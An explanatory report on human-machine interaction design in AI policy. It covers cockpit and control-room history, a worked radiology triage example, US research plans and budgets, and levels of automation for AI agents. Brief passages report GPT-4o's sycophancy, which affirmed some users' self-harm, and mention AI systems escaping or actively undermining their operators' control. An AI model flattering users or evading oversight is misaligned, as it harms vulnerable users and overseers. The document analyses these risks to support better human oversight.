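# Human-machine interaction design in AI policy: interfaces, oversight and the division of control

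## What human-machine interaction design is

Human-machine interaction design determines what people see, decide and can change when they use or supervise an automated system. The system may be an autopilot, a reactor control room, a program that ranks job applicants or a chatbot. Much of the work goes into the interface, meaning the displays, alerts, explanations and controls through which a person and a system interact. The rest concerns the division of control, meaning which parts of the task fall to the person or the machine and when either can override the other. Governments fund research and write rules on the subject because a system that performs well on its own can still do harm through the way people use, trust or supervise it.

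Any human-machine interaction design has to settle what the person sees, what they decide and what they can change. For example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital tool that analyses CT scans of the head (cross-sectional X-ray images) for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that the patient has a haemorrhage. A radiologist, the doctor who specialises in reading such images, reviews the highlighted regions and makes the diagnosis, often under time pressure.

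The radiologist might see a number, a coloured outline or only a red mark beside the patient's name, either before or after she has looked at the scan herself. She decides the diagnosis, but if the software also sorts the queue, it determines which patient she gets to first, so part of the judgement has moved to the machine. She may be able to dismiss a flag, correct the record, pull a scan forward or have the tool switched off when it is working badly, or she may be able to do none of these. A good answer to one of the questions of what she sees, what she decides and what she can change doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, she might have a clear screen but no way to register disagreement, or full authority to overrule the tool but too little information to know when she should.

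### How it differs from safety and security

Model safety and security are neighbouring subjects that sound similar. Model safety is about whether the system behaves as its makers intended, and security is about whether an attacker can misuse or break it.

Suppose a patient with a small bleed goes home undiagnosed. The software may have missed the bleed because its developers trained it on too few scans of that sort, which is a failure of the model. Somebody may have tampered with the image file so that the software would pass it as clean, which is a failure of security. Or the software may have worked as intended and marked the right spot, but the radiologist, who had already dismissed a dozen false flags that night, dismissed this one too. In that last case, the hospital needs to look at how many false flags it lets through, what a flag looks like, and how easy it is to dismiss one.

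Gaube and colleagues distinguish three sources of risk: technical breakdowns, hard-to-detect attacks, and badly designed human roles, which can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. They also count recognising failures and spotting malicious manipulation among a human supervisor's tasks, so a poor interface weakens the defences against breakdowns and attacks as well. A good interface, however, cannot fix a bad detector.

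### Cockpits and control rooms

The field grew up around military aircraft. After a series of runway crashes of B-17 bombers around the time of the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found that pilots were confusing controls, particularly those for the flaps and the landing gear, which sat close together and had similar shapes. His remedy was to give controls distinct shapes so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Conventional aircraft still have such controls, according to *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), an article in the US Air Force magazine The Mobility Forum.

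Another psychologist, Paul Fitts, arrived at Wright Field in Ohio in July 1945 and helped to turn this sort of repair into a research programme. In *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, Fitts (1947) wrote that the aim was equipment "adapted to the requirements of the man who is to use it". Until then, Fitts wrote, engineers had worked mostly on mechanical efficiency, while psychologists had concentrated on selecting and training men for existing equipment. One pilot in the volume describes the last few seconds before reaching the field when landing on instruments. He has to lower the wheels, change the propeller pitch, drop the flaps and make radio calls, all while holding the aircraft on a radio beam, and nine times out of ten he gets the wheels and flaps right but ends up off the beam. A clearer dial would have given him only limited help, because he also had too much to do at once,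 which is a problem with the division of work.

Pilots' own accounts of their mistakes provided evidence that the equipment was partly to blame. Fitts and Jones (1947), in *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, collected 270 errors in reading instruments and sorted them into nine classes. The most common single mistake, with 36 cases, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, which they attributed to the difficulty of combining several pointers into one figure. In 47 cases pilots read an indication backwards, such as mistaking a left bank for a right one, so their correction made matters worse. In 25 they trusted an instrument that had stopped working properly. The errors were not confined to beginners or any other group of pilots, and Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should make it possible to eliminate most of them.

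That conclusion was a forecast, and Fitts and Jones said that redesign would have to wait for much more research. Pilots supplied the accounts from memory, so the counts show what kinds of error happen but are weak evidence of how often. Still, the idea spread. Fitts and Jones also collected accounts of 460 errors in operating controls, and that December Air & Space Forces Magazine (1947) ran a feature on 460 pilot errors, subtitled "Cockpit trouble is often built into the airplane".

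The best-known case from a control room came three decades later, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, and a relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. Within seconds, pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. Then the pressure fell, and the control system cut the power holding the valve open. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.

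On the control panel, the light for that valve went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the electromagnet that opened the valve had power, not the valve's actual position. A dark light therefore meant only that the command to close had been sent. Normally the valve closed when the power was cut, so the operators had no reason to think about the difference.

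Most of the other clues were ambiguous. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but operators knew of an earlier leak there and blamed the heat on that. The gauges for the tank catching the escaping water were on a panel behind the main one. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. Meanwhile, the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank beneath the relief valve. The operators had been trained to read a high level there as a sign of too much water in the system, and no instrument measured the level in the core itself. So they throttled back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, which deprived the overheating core of water. Well over two hours passed before someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. By the end, roughly half the core had melted.

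The failure in this case concerns the first of the three questions, what the operators saw. They had control of the backup valve throughout and the decision was theirs, but what they saw kept them from using either well. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, drew the general lesson that automated equipment works under normal conditions but gives inadequate feedback to the people in charge, which causes trouble when events go beyond what the equipment can handle. His solution is to improve the feedback rather than remove the automation. After the accident, US regulators required plants to install direct indicators of relief-valve position.

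As a teaching case, though, the valve light can make the accident look simpler than it was. With an accurate light, the operators would very likely have found the leak sooner, but their training about water levels would still have been misleading, and they would still have been used to a leaky valve. A panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, made a similar point about the years that followed. The panel thought it natural that the industry and its regulator had focused on the control-room interface, and agreed that the interface is critical to safety, but it broadened "human factors" to include how people maintain, organise, manage and regulate a plant. Any claim that a better screen would have prevented an accident calls for the same caution.

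### What AI adds

Personal computers brought these questions into offices in the 1980s, and the discipline of human-computer interaction formed around them. Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021), in *From Human-Computer Interaction to Human-AI Interaction*, argue that AI requires the discipline to develop further. Conventional automation follows fixed rules and produces predictable results. With an autopilot, for example, the pilot supervises instead of flying, and takes over in conditions the designers did not provide for. An AI system can act in situations its designers did not fully anticipate and produce results they did not specify. Other researchers see only a difference of degree, an extension of the "levels of automation" scale that engineers have used since the 1970s. Whichever side is right, four practical differences matter to the person using the system.

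The first is that the output is probabilistic. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, contrasts the deterministic output of older machines with AI output that is indeterminate and possibly biased. The CT software may well return the same score every time it analyses the same scan, but whether the patient is bleeding remains uncertain. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The software flags 95 of those, along with 45 (5%) of the 900 clean scans. The radiologist then faces 140 flags, about a third of them wrong, and 860 unflagged scans, five of which hide a bleed. The valve light gave a false reading because a part had stuck, and an engineer could rewire it. The CT tool makes errors at some rate even when it works exactly as it should, and nobody can predict which scans they will affect. Chance plays a more literal part in most chatbots, which pick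 their words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently.

AI systems are also opaque. Anyone with the wiring diagram could have worked out what the lamp at Three Mile Island really indicated. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, has no comparable diagram, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical settings adjusted during training. When the software outlines a patch of the scan, the radiologist can see where it found something but has to guess why.

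Fluency also matters, most of all when the software writes text. Some radiology tools draft the report as well as marking the image, and a draft containing a mistake can read as smoothly as a correct one. People usually take hesitation or clumsy wording as a reason to check, but generated text often lacks these signs. The pilots who trusted dead instruments in 1947 had a related problem, though a pilot can at least cross-check one dial against another. The resulting tendency to follow automated advice without checking it is called automation bias, and researchers have studied it in many experiments.

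Finally, AI systems change. The developer may release a new version that catches more small bleeds but raises more false alarms. Performance can also shift without a software change, because the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different mix of patients. Gaube and colleagues list such drift among the main difficulties for human supervision. A pilot could spend a career learning the quirks of one altimeter, but a radiologist who has learned over a year that the tool struggles near the base of the skull may find that her knowledge is suddenly out of date, possibly without any notice on the screen.

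The older research is still relevant despite these differences. With both the stuck valve and the missed bleed, someone has to judge how far to trust an indication that is usually right.

### The people around the scanner

Several people and organisations are involved with the CT tool, and much of the policy argument is about which of them should do what. The radiologist uses the tool, and a senior radiologist audits her decisions and looks for faults in the output. The hospital chose the tool, sets the protocol for its use and decides how much time anyone gets for checking. The company developed the software, sells it and issues the updates.

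European law calls the company the provider, because it develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the hospital the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. The distinction matters because each controls things the other can't. The company can retrain the model or redesign the alert, and the hospital can hire a second reader for the night shift. A hospital that builds its own tool may be both provider and deployer.

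Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risks of its use, and an overseer is a person who has that assignment. Gaube and colleagues, whose layered framework is the source of the CT example, insist that oversight doesn't arise incidentally and that an organisation has to designate and train people for it. A radiologist who happens to notice a mistake is being a good doctor, but she is an overseer only if the hospital has also given her that job. She could then check the software's output on each patient while her senior colleague looks for patterns across many patients.

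Two more phrases describe a person's role in the machine's decisions. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, while a person on the loop watches the system act and steps in when needed. If the person does nothing, perhaps because she is busy or asleep, the decision waits when she is in the loop but goes ahead when she is on it.

The CT tool can involve both at once. The radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis, because no diagnosis enters the record until she signs it. If the software reorders her worklist by itself and she can move a scan back up, she is only on the loop for the order of patients, and on a busy night she may not check the order. The senior radiologist who reviews last month's cases is neither in nor on the loop for those patients, because their diagnoses have already taken effect, but her findings can change how the hospital handles later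 cases.

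## Why governments list it beside safety and security

US research officials usually write about "human-AI collaboration" or "human-AI teaming" rather than "human-machine interaction design". For ten years they have listed this work near safety and security among the government's AI research priorities, but lately they have justified it more by productivity than by preventing harm.

### The research plans of 2016, 2019 and 2023

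*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) set seven priorities for publicly funded AI research. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Strategy 2 was to develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration, because the council expected most AI systems to work with people rather than replace them. Strategy 4 was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and it called for assurance, before the systems came into wide use, that they would operate in a controlled and well-understood way. The council's 2019 and 2023 updates to the plan kept both headings and their numbers through two changes of president.

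The contents of Strategy 2 changed more than its title. In 2019 the council tied it to the future of work, but also warned that poor design could lead to "excessive complexity, undertrust, or overtrust". To prevent this, it cited an engineering psychology textbook and recommended four principles, most of which would have been familiar to Fitts in 1947. Designers should make interfaces intuitive, keep operators informed of the system's state and any change in it, keep them trained (including in how the system is likely to fail), and let them decide whether to use the automation.

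The 2023 plan goes furthest towards a safety rationale. It adds the aim of reducing harm from "human misuse of AI-enabled applications". It calls for research on keeping users' trust in line with what an unpredictable system can deliver, and for "recorders" so that investigators can work out why a human-AI team failed. It also says that putting a person in the loop can make a system look more robust or fair but doesn't always catch mistakes or lead to sound decisions, which means governments can't treat a person's presence as proof of safety.

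Strategy 4 focuses less on the people using the system. The council defined safety there as "mitigating against a system producing new harm", which is broad enough to cover an alert that leads a doctor to dismiss a real bleed. But the research it proposed under that heading is mostly about software. It called for work on safe human-machine interactions in one sentence, then moved on in the same paragraph to formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving what a program can and can't do), programming languages and compilers.

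### The 2026 budget

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) is the most recent account of federal spending. The council published it in May 2026 to accompany the president's budget request for fiscal year 2026. The supplement's summary of federal AI research lists human-AI collaboration just before AI security and resilience. The fuller entry is titled "Strengthening human-AI collaboration to enhance U.S. productivity". Officials want systems that improve human decisions, raise workers' output and make operations more effective in war, homeland security and critical infrastructure. The entry mentions reducing the risks of AI only in passing. Research on whether people can control and steer an AI system appears under security.

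Related work appears under other headings too. In the robotics entry, officials ask for physically safe teamwork between people and robots, with intuitive interfaces. In the cybersecurity entry, they treat design for people as a protective measure. They note that many attacks exploit what individual users do, and ask for systems that place less of the burden of security on users.

An agency may pay for a different design depending on whether its goal is productivity or safety. In the invented example of the CT tool, the software flagged 140 of 1,000 scans. A screen that made the radiologist spend another thirty seconds on each flagged scan would add 70 minutes per thousand scans. A hospital that judged tools by scans read per hour would reject that screen, while one that counted missed bleeds might buy it. The two aims conflict when safety requires someone to slow down, but they often agree,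 because a confusing display both wastes time and causes mistakes. When they agree, a productivity budget also pays for safety.

The council also has a separate budget category for human interaction with computing. It covers interface design, usability and decision support, but also virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces and exoskeletons.

| Research category, $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request | Change, 2025 to 2026 |
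|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interaction with computing | 700.3 | 715.4 | 367.0 | −49% |
| of which related to AI | 219.7 | 254.7 | 97.1 | −62% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 | −22% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 745.9 | 833.8 | 502.9 | −40% |
| All networking and computing research | 11,218.1 | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 | −33% |

The request would cut funding for human interaction by almost half, compared with a third for the whole programme, and would cut its AI-related part most sharply. However, about half of the reduction is at the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency, whose whole computing research budget would shrink by 41%. The figures therefore reflect cuts to medical research as much as any view about interfaces. This is also only a request, and the council notes that agencies tend to spend more than requested in high-priority areas.

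The table also does not show everything the government spends on the subject, because the council gives no separate sum for human-AI collaboration within the AI category. A study of whether intelligence analysts trust a model too much might therefore count as AI research, while an exoskeleton counts as human interaction.

### Where the subject drops out

Two later documents from the same administration cover it more briefly. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, updates the list of technologies critical to national security, which spans fourteen areas. Under AI and autonomy, the list includes interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) together with control, and also AI security. It has no heading for human-machine interfaces, and brain-computer interfaces appear under future computing, next to supercomputers and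 specialised chips.

Agencies can still study a subject that has no heading of its own, and the White House describes the entries under each area as illustrations of its scope. But it also tells agencies to give the listed areas a dedicated focus in their research, so a named subject has an advantage when they divide up their budgets. The omission is odd because, according to another passage in the strategy, military uses of advanced technology leave less time for decisions. When operators have less time, what they see first and what they can still stop matter more.

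In July, the president's science adviser and his budget director had told agencies what to favour in their 2028 research budgets. Their memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), doesn't mention human-AI collaboration, interaction or oversight. The closest it comes is listing "brain-machine interfaces" among the fields that basic biology supports. Kratsios and Vought do ask for laboratories in which AI systems form hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results in real time. Someone will have to decide what the scientists in such a laboratory see and when they can intervene, but the memo doesn't make that a research priority. Kratsios had also signed the foreword to the 2019 plan, which noted that nobody responding to the government's consultation had called for removing any of the strategies.

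An international group of scientists has divided up the field in a similar way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than a hundred contributors from thirteen countries, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, all taking part as individuals. The main report sorts technical safety research into risk assessment, development, control and societal resilience. It has no section on human-AI interaction, but under risk assessment Bengio and colleagues write that safety is "not just about individual systems, but also their interaction with users". A companion report on AI agents includes human oversight among its principles.

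### The argument for public action

These documents supply most of the parts of an argument for treating interaction design as a public responsibility:

1. How much harm an AI system does depends on the people using it as well as on the system.
2. A safer or better-secured model does not by itself correct misuse, misreading or misplaced trust.
3. Developers and buyers have too little reason to pay for the remedy.
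4. Public research and rules should therefore supply it.

### Harm depends on people and system together

The number of bleeds missed when using the CT tool can depend heavily on the radiologist. Of the 100 patients with a bleed, the software flags 95 and misses five. Suppose the radiologist dismisses ten of the 95 correct flags and spots one of the five bleeds the software missed. Fourteen patients then go home undiagnosed, ten of them despite a correct flag. A software update that found every bleed would prevent at most four of these missed diagnoses, while a clearer alert that halved the wrong dismissals would prevent five.

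With other numbers the software would matter more, and real rates have to come from experiments on how people rely on automated advice. The example shows only that the software's error rate isn't enough to work out the harm. Bengio and colleagues take a similar view of system safety assessment, long used in aircraft and nuclear control, which tests whether a critical system keeps working despite human error. They add that such wider audits are still uncommon in AI.

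One objection is that some of the gravest harms people fear from AI can happen without any user misunderstanding the system. A criminal who uses a model to plan a cyberattack may understand it well, and a clearer interface would only help him. An AI system that escaped its operators' control could do damage even if they had understood everything it displayed.

Misuse covers both attackers who mean harm, such as criminals, and employees who are merely careless, and interaction design mainly helps with the employees. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control to include cases in which people passively cede control as well as those in which a system actively undermines it, and they note that people might also deliberately release highly autonomous systems. At least part of that risk therefore depends on what operators can see and stop.

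### Would better models be enough?

The more common objection is that better models will shrink the problem. Suppose an update cuts the CT tool's false flags from 45 to 10. The radiologist would have less reason to regard flags as a nuisance, so she might well dismiss fewer correct ones, even though the screen looks the same.

A stronger version of the objection is that if the radiologist dismisses ten correct flags to catch one extra bleed, the hospital could remove her from the decision. Five patients would then go home undiagnosed instead of fourteen, but the 45 healthy patients with false flags would go on to further tests or treatment because nobody would clear them. Whether that is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Removing the radiologist is also a decision about how to divide control, so a better model changes the design question but doesn't settle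 it.

People can also misread a system however reliable it is. The valve light at Three Mile Island worked as built, and a more reliable one would have gone dark at the same moment. The operators needed a light that showed the valve's actual position. Similarly, protecting a CT image from tampering doesn't help a radiologist who misunderstands the probability printed beside it.

Users can also trust a tool too little, and then a better model may bring less benefit than its makers expect. If the radiologist learned to ignore the old version and nobody tells her about the update, she may keep dismissing flags that now deserve her attention. Too much trust becomes a problem because a user who rarely sees a mistake gets little practice at spotting one.

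Some harms that arise between a person and a system do require changes to the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025, the company's tests reportedly failed to detect how sycophantic the model was, meaning how readily it told users what they wanted to hear. It went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. The remedies Bengio and colleagues propose include better ways of specifying and checking a model's behaviour, which supports the objection. But they also call for trials of the effects on users' mental health, with a cautious, gradual release like that of a new drug. Developers may therefore have to study users to discover that a model needs changing.

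Better models therefore solve part of the problem, and sometimes a large part. The argument holds as long as some of the problem remains, and the valve light example shows that this can happen.

### Who has a reason to pay?

The claim about incentives is harder to establish. In 2016 the council assumed that industry would invest too little in some important areas of AI research, because of "the typical underinvestment problem surrounding public goods". In economics, a public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to keep from those who haven't paid. If a software company spends years learning which kind of alert tired radiologists take seriously, its rivals can copy the alert from the screen. The company then bears the whole cost of the research but keeps only part of the benefit.

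A hospital can compare the detection rates in two brochures, but before buying it can't easily tell how many correct flags its own staff will dismiss on a night shift. If it can't see the difference, it has little reason to pay extra for the better design. A patient sent home with a bleed because staff dismissed a correct flag had no say in the purchase.

One objection is that the government need not pay for good interfaces if customers already want them. People abandon software that confuses them, and companies spend money to prevent that. The 2019 plan acknowledged that the private sector had published its own principles for human-AI collaboration.

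That is true of the qualities customers notice. A radiologist will notice on her first day that she can dismiss a flag with one click, and she'll probably like it. If that click leads to a missed bleed, people may not make the connection until weeks later, if at all. So vendors have a strong reason to make the tool pleasant and quick, and a weaker one to make the user pause at the right moment. A hospital that tracked its mistakes closely, or expected to pay for them, would have more reason to care about those pauses, so the strength of the objection varies with the buyer.

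History gives some support to the case for intervention. Much of the early cockpit research took place at a military airfield, and US regulators had to require direct indicators of relief-valve position after Three Mile Island. Bengio and colleagues, writing about AI safety in general, say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. But none of this measures how much companies underspend on interaction design, and the 2016 plan presents underinvestment as an assumption. That assumption is the weakest step in the argument, and it is most plausible where the harm falls on outsiders or takes a long time to appear.

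### What public money and rules should do

Even someone who accepts all of this might prefer to spend public money on improving the model. A fix to a model can reach every user with the next update, whereas a better alert for radiologists may not help air traffic controllers. In 2019 the council itself described most existing approaches to human-AI collaboration as "point solutions" that work only in particular settings.

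The usual reply is that public money adds less to work on models because companies already spend heavily on it. Kratsios and Vought tell agencies to favour AI research that industry is unlikely to pursue, and they see the government's strength in work whose benefits are "long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately". Research on how people supervise AI fits that description well, though they leave it out of their memo.

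But this reply works best against spending on more capable models. Bengio and colleagues say that investment in capabilities also continues to outpace research on making models safe. An official choosing between a project on interpretability and one on alarm design can't decide by pointing to private spending on chatbots. She would need to know which project prevents more harm per dollar, which budget tables don't show.

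The 2023 plan separates the technical problem of explaining a model from helping users make sense of its behaviour at work. It cites research showing that people generally overestimate how well others understand them, so an engineer writing an explanation for a doctor may think it is clearer than it is. A tool that shows why CT software marked part of a scan may help the engineer who built the software but not the radiologist who uses it. A government that funds interpretability, as the White House list encourages, therefore has a reason to fund some interaction research too.

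The case for rules is separate from the case for research. Research may help if nobody knows how to design a good alert, but if companies know how and leave it out because the harm falls on patients, another study won't change much, while a rule or the threat of a lawsuit might. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar situation with protecting children from AI-generated abuse images, where the science is relatively mature and the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can easily remove.

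The White House wants to remove excessive regulation that holds back industry, and a rule that fixed the layout of a screen could indeed keep developers from using a better one. A rule that only required a person in the loop would be easier to satisfy, but it would risk the false reassurance that the council warned of in 2023. Regulators could instead require evidence of results, such as what share of the software's mistakes users catch under normal working conditions. They would need research on how to measure that and what rate a hospital could reasonably expect.

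## Dividing control between people and machines

A rule that requires a person in the loop still leaves open which steps the person does, which the machine does, and who can overrule whom. Engineers have graded such arrangements since the 1970s. Many of the scales now proposed for AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools or devices) are based on one that two researchers developed for underwater robots.

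### Ten levels and four stages

The robots were mechanical arms on undersea vehicles, which an operator steered from a distance by video. Computers of the time could run a short routine, such as unscrewing a nut, but nobody could trust them with a whole job. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how the operator and the computer might divide the work, and their ten levels of automation became the standard list:

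| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
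| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it is set to do so in that case |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The most important break is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, so she is in the loop. At level 6 it acts unless she objects, which puts her on the loop. From level 7 to level 9 the computer has the same power to act, and only what the person finds out changes. The scale therefore uses one number for both authority and information, although the two can vary independently.

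A single level also describes the whole system, although most systems do several things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. The CT tool needs two columns, one for the diagnosis and one for the order of patients.

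| Stage | Diagnosis | Order of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: every scan goes to the software, though the radiologist looks up the patient's history herself | High: the software uses the same scans |
| Analysing it | High: the software outlines suspect regions and gives a probability | High: it ranks scans by that probability |
| Deciding | Level 4: it suggests an answer and she makes the diagnosis | Level 7: it picks the order |
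| Acting | Level 1: she signs the report | Level 7: it rearranges the list, which shows her the new order |

The label "level 4" would accurately describe this tool's role in the diagnosis but not its role in the queue. The stages also show how a person can formally keep a decision but lose much of their control over it. If the radiologist received only flagged scans, she would still diagnose each one, but she would never see the bleeds that the software had missed.

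How well people perform a task depends partly on which stage of it is automated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people carried out a fast-changing control task with different parts automated. Their performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked, but people who had given up that part recovered less well when it failed. Automating the choice between options lowered their workload and improved their grasp of the situation, but hardly improved their performance. They performed significantly worse when they drew up the options together with the computer than when either did it alone. Sharing a step can therefore be worse than giving it entirely to the person or the computer, at least in a laboratory task.

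### Objections to a single scale

The ten levels form a single scale, on which more automation appears to mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a false choice and puts automation and human control on separate axes. A bicycle has low automation and high control, an airbag has the reverse, and a mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both in most cases. A digital camera achieves this by setting the focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment. Similarly, a surgical robot can let a surgeon cut more precisely than she could by hand.

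Too much automation or too much human control can be dangerous. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls these failures over-automation and over-control. Over-control is easier to forget. Shneiderman's remedies for it include ignition locks that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars and systems that keep train drivers from taking curves too fast.

The two axes work well for a whole task but less well for a single decision. When a car's computer and its driver disagree about braking, one has to prevail, so one side gains control only if the other loses it. The camera avoids this trade-off because taking a photograph involves many decisions, and the photographer keeps the ones she cares about. The four stages already imply something close to this. The diagram also has no units, so two engineers could place the same product in different corners. Still, it helps people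 stop assuming that any added automation must reduce the user's control. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the published levels.

A different objection applies to both schemes. They encourage designers to treat a task as a set of separate parts and to move some of them from the person to the machine. The US aviation regulator's design standard, FAA's *Automation* (2003), similarly describes automation as a device independently doing something that a human used to do. But moving some parts of a task changes the parts left to the person. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. The usual design leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, so she gets the hardest part of the job and little of the routine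 practice that would prepare her for it (the resulting loss of skill is called deskilling).

The 1995 grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty shows how automation changes a navigator's work. The ship's satellite receiver lost its signal and switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. For more than 24 hours the crew followed a convincing electronic chart while the error grew. They discounted lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, and discovered the fault when the ship ran aground near Nantucket. Because the receiver had taken over finding the ship's position, the crew had the new task of checking that it was still doing so, which was duller and easier to neglect than finding the position themselves.

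The CT tool would change the radiologist's work in the same way. In the invented example from the earlier sections, 100 of 1,000 scans showed a bleed, and the software flagged 140 scans, 95 of them correctly. If the hospital let the software clear the other 860, she would have 86% fewer scans to read. But instead of searching for a bleed that appears in one scan out of ten, she would be picking out false alarms among scans of which about two in three show a bleed. An estimate of the time saved would probably be wrong if it assumed that she still spent the same time on each scan. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) adds that turning a person from an active controller into a passive monitor is especially problematic when society still holds them responsible for the outcome.

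### Letting the division move

In mixed-initiative design, either the person or the software can start a step, and the division of control shifts with the situation. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) sets out when software should step in, using a Microsoft Research program called LookOut. The program scanned each email a user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment for her to correct.

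The choice depends on expected value, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an appointment. Then

value of acting = *p* × (value of acting when she wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when she doesn't)

and the same formula, with different values, covers asking and doing nothing. With some invented numbers, say that the right response is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 either way because it costs her a moment. Acting is then worth *p* and doing nothing is worth 1 − *p*. The program should stay quiet when *p* is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and 80%, and act when it is higher. If she is busy and a question annoys her more, so that asking is worth only 0.6, the range for asking shrinks to between 40% and 60%.

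On the ten-level scale, LookOut moved between roughly levels 1, 5 and 7 from one email to the next. Horvitz also let users set the thresholds and limited the consequences of mistakes. If the program could not work out an exact time, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

The method is harder to apply when mistakes are serious. Its formula needs a believable probability and someone's judgement of how bad each mistake is. Rough values are enough for a calendar, where a wrong entry takes a few seconds to delete. To use the formula for detecting haemorrhages, a hospital would have to state how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case, and patients might disagree with its figure.

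Recent systems for generative AI use similar ideas. In *Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026), an AI agent saves the result of each stage as an ordinary file, which a person can edit before the next stage begins. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) applies thresholds to medication instructions that a language model writes for patients. If automated checks find text that is too hard to read, or a dose that contradicts the prescription data, a person must review the instructions before they go out. Jerry and colleagues have not yet tested the design with users. A person reviews only what the checks catch or mark as uncertain, so an error that passes the checks without being marked reaches the patient unreviewed.

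### Grading AI agents by the user's role

AI agents have revived interest in levels of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on how well the agent performs, on the role the agent plays and on the role left to the user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) focus on the user and name five roles.

| Level and user's role | Who leads | How the user can step in |
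|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and the agent helps on request | Nothing happens without her say-so |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work | She can edit the plan or take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and asks for her views | She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs a signature | She supplies passwords and approves or rejects particular actions |
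| 5. Observer | The agent does everything | She can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Their main claim is that a developer chooses the level, regardless of the agent's capabilities. They imagine asking one agent, with the same model and tools at every level, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1 the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3 the agent drafts a plan and asks which literature to explore further. At level 5 it delivers a finished report. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions, and a simple one can work at level 5 on a narrow job.

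This corrects a common assumption that agents must become more independent as they become more capable. It also gives buyers a useful question to ask, though they need to check whose role a label describes. On the agent-role scale that *Defining AI Agents* reproduces, "consultant" is level 2 and refers to the AI, which speaks when consulted. On the user-role scale, it is level 3 and refers to the human, who waits to be asked.

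Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. Their test starts with no user involvement and adds more in each round until the agent succeeds at its tasks. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. This partly measures capability, which they set out to separate from autonomy. An incompetent agent built to act without asking anyone would fail the early rounds and could receive a misleadingly low level. A certifier would do better to also check what the agent does when nobody answers its questions.

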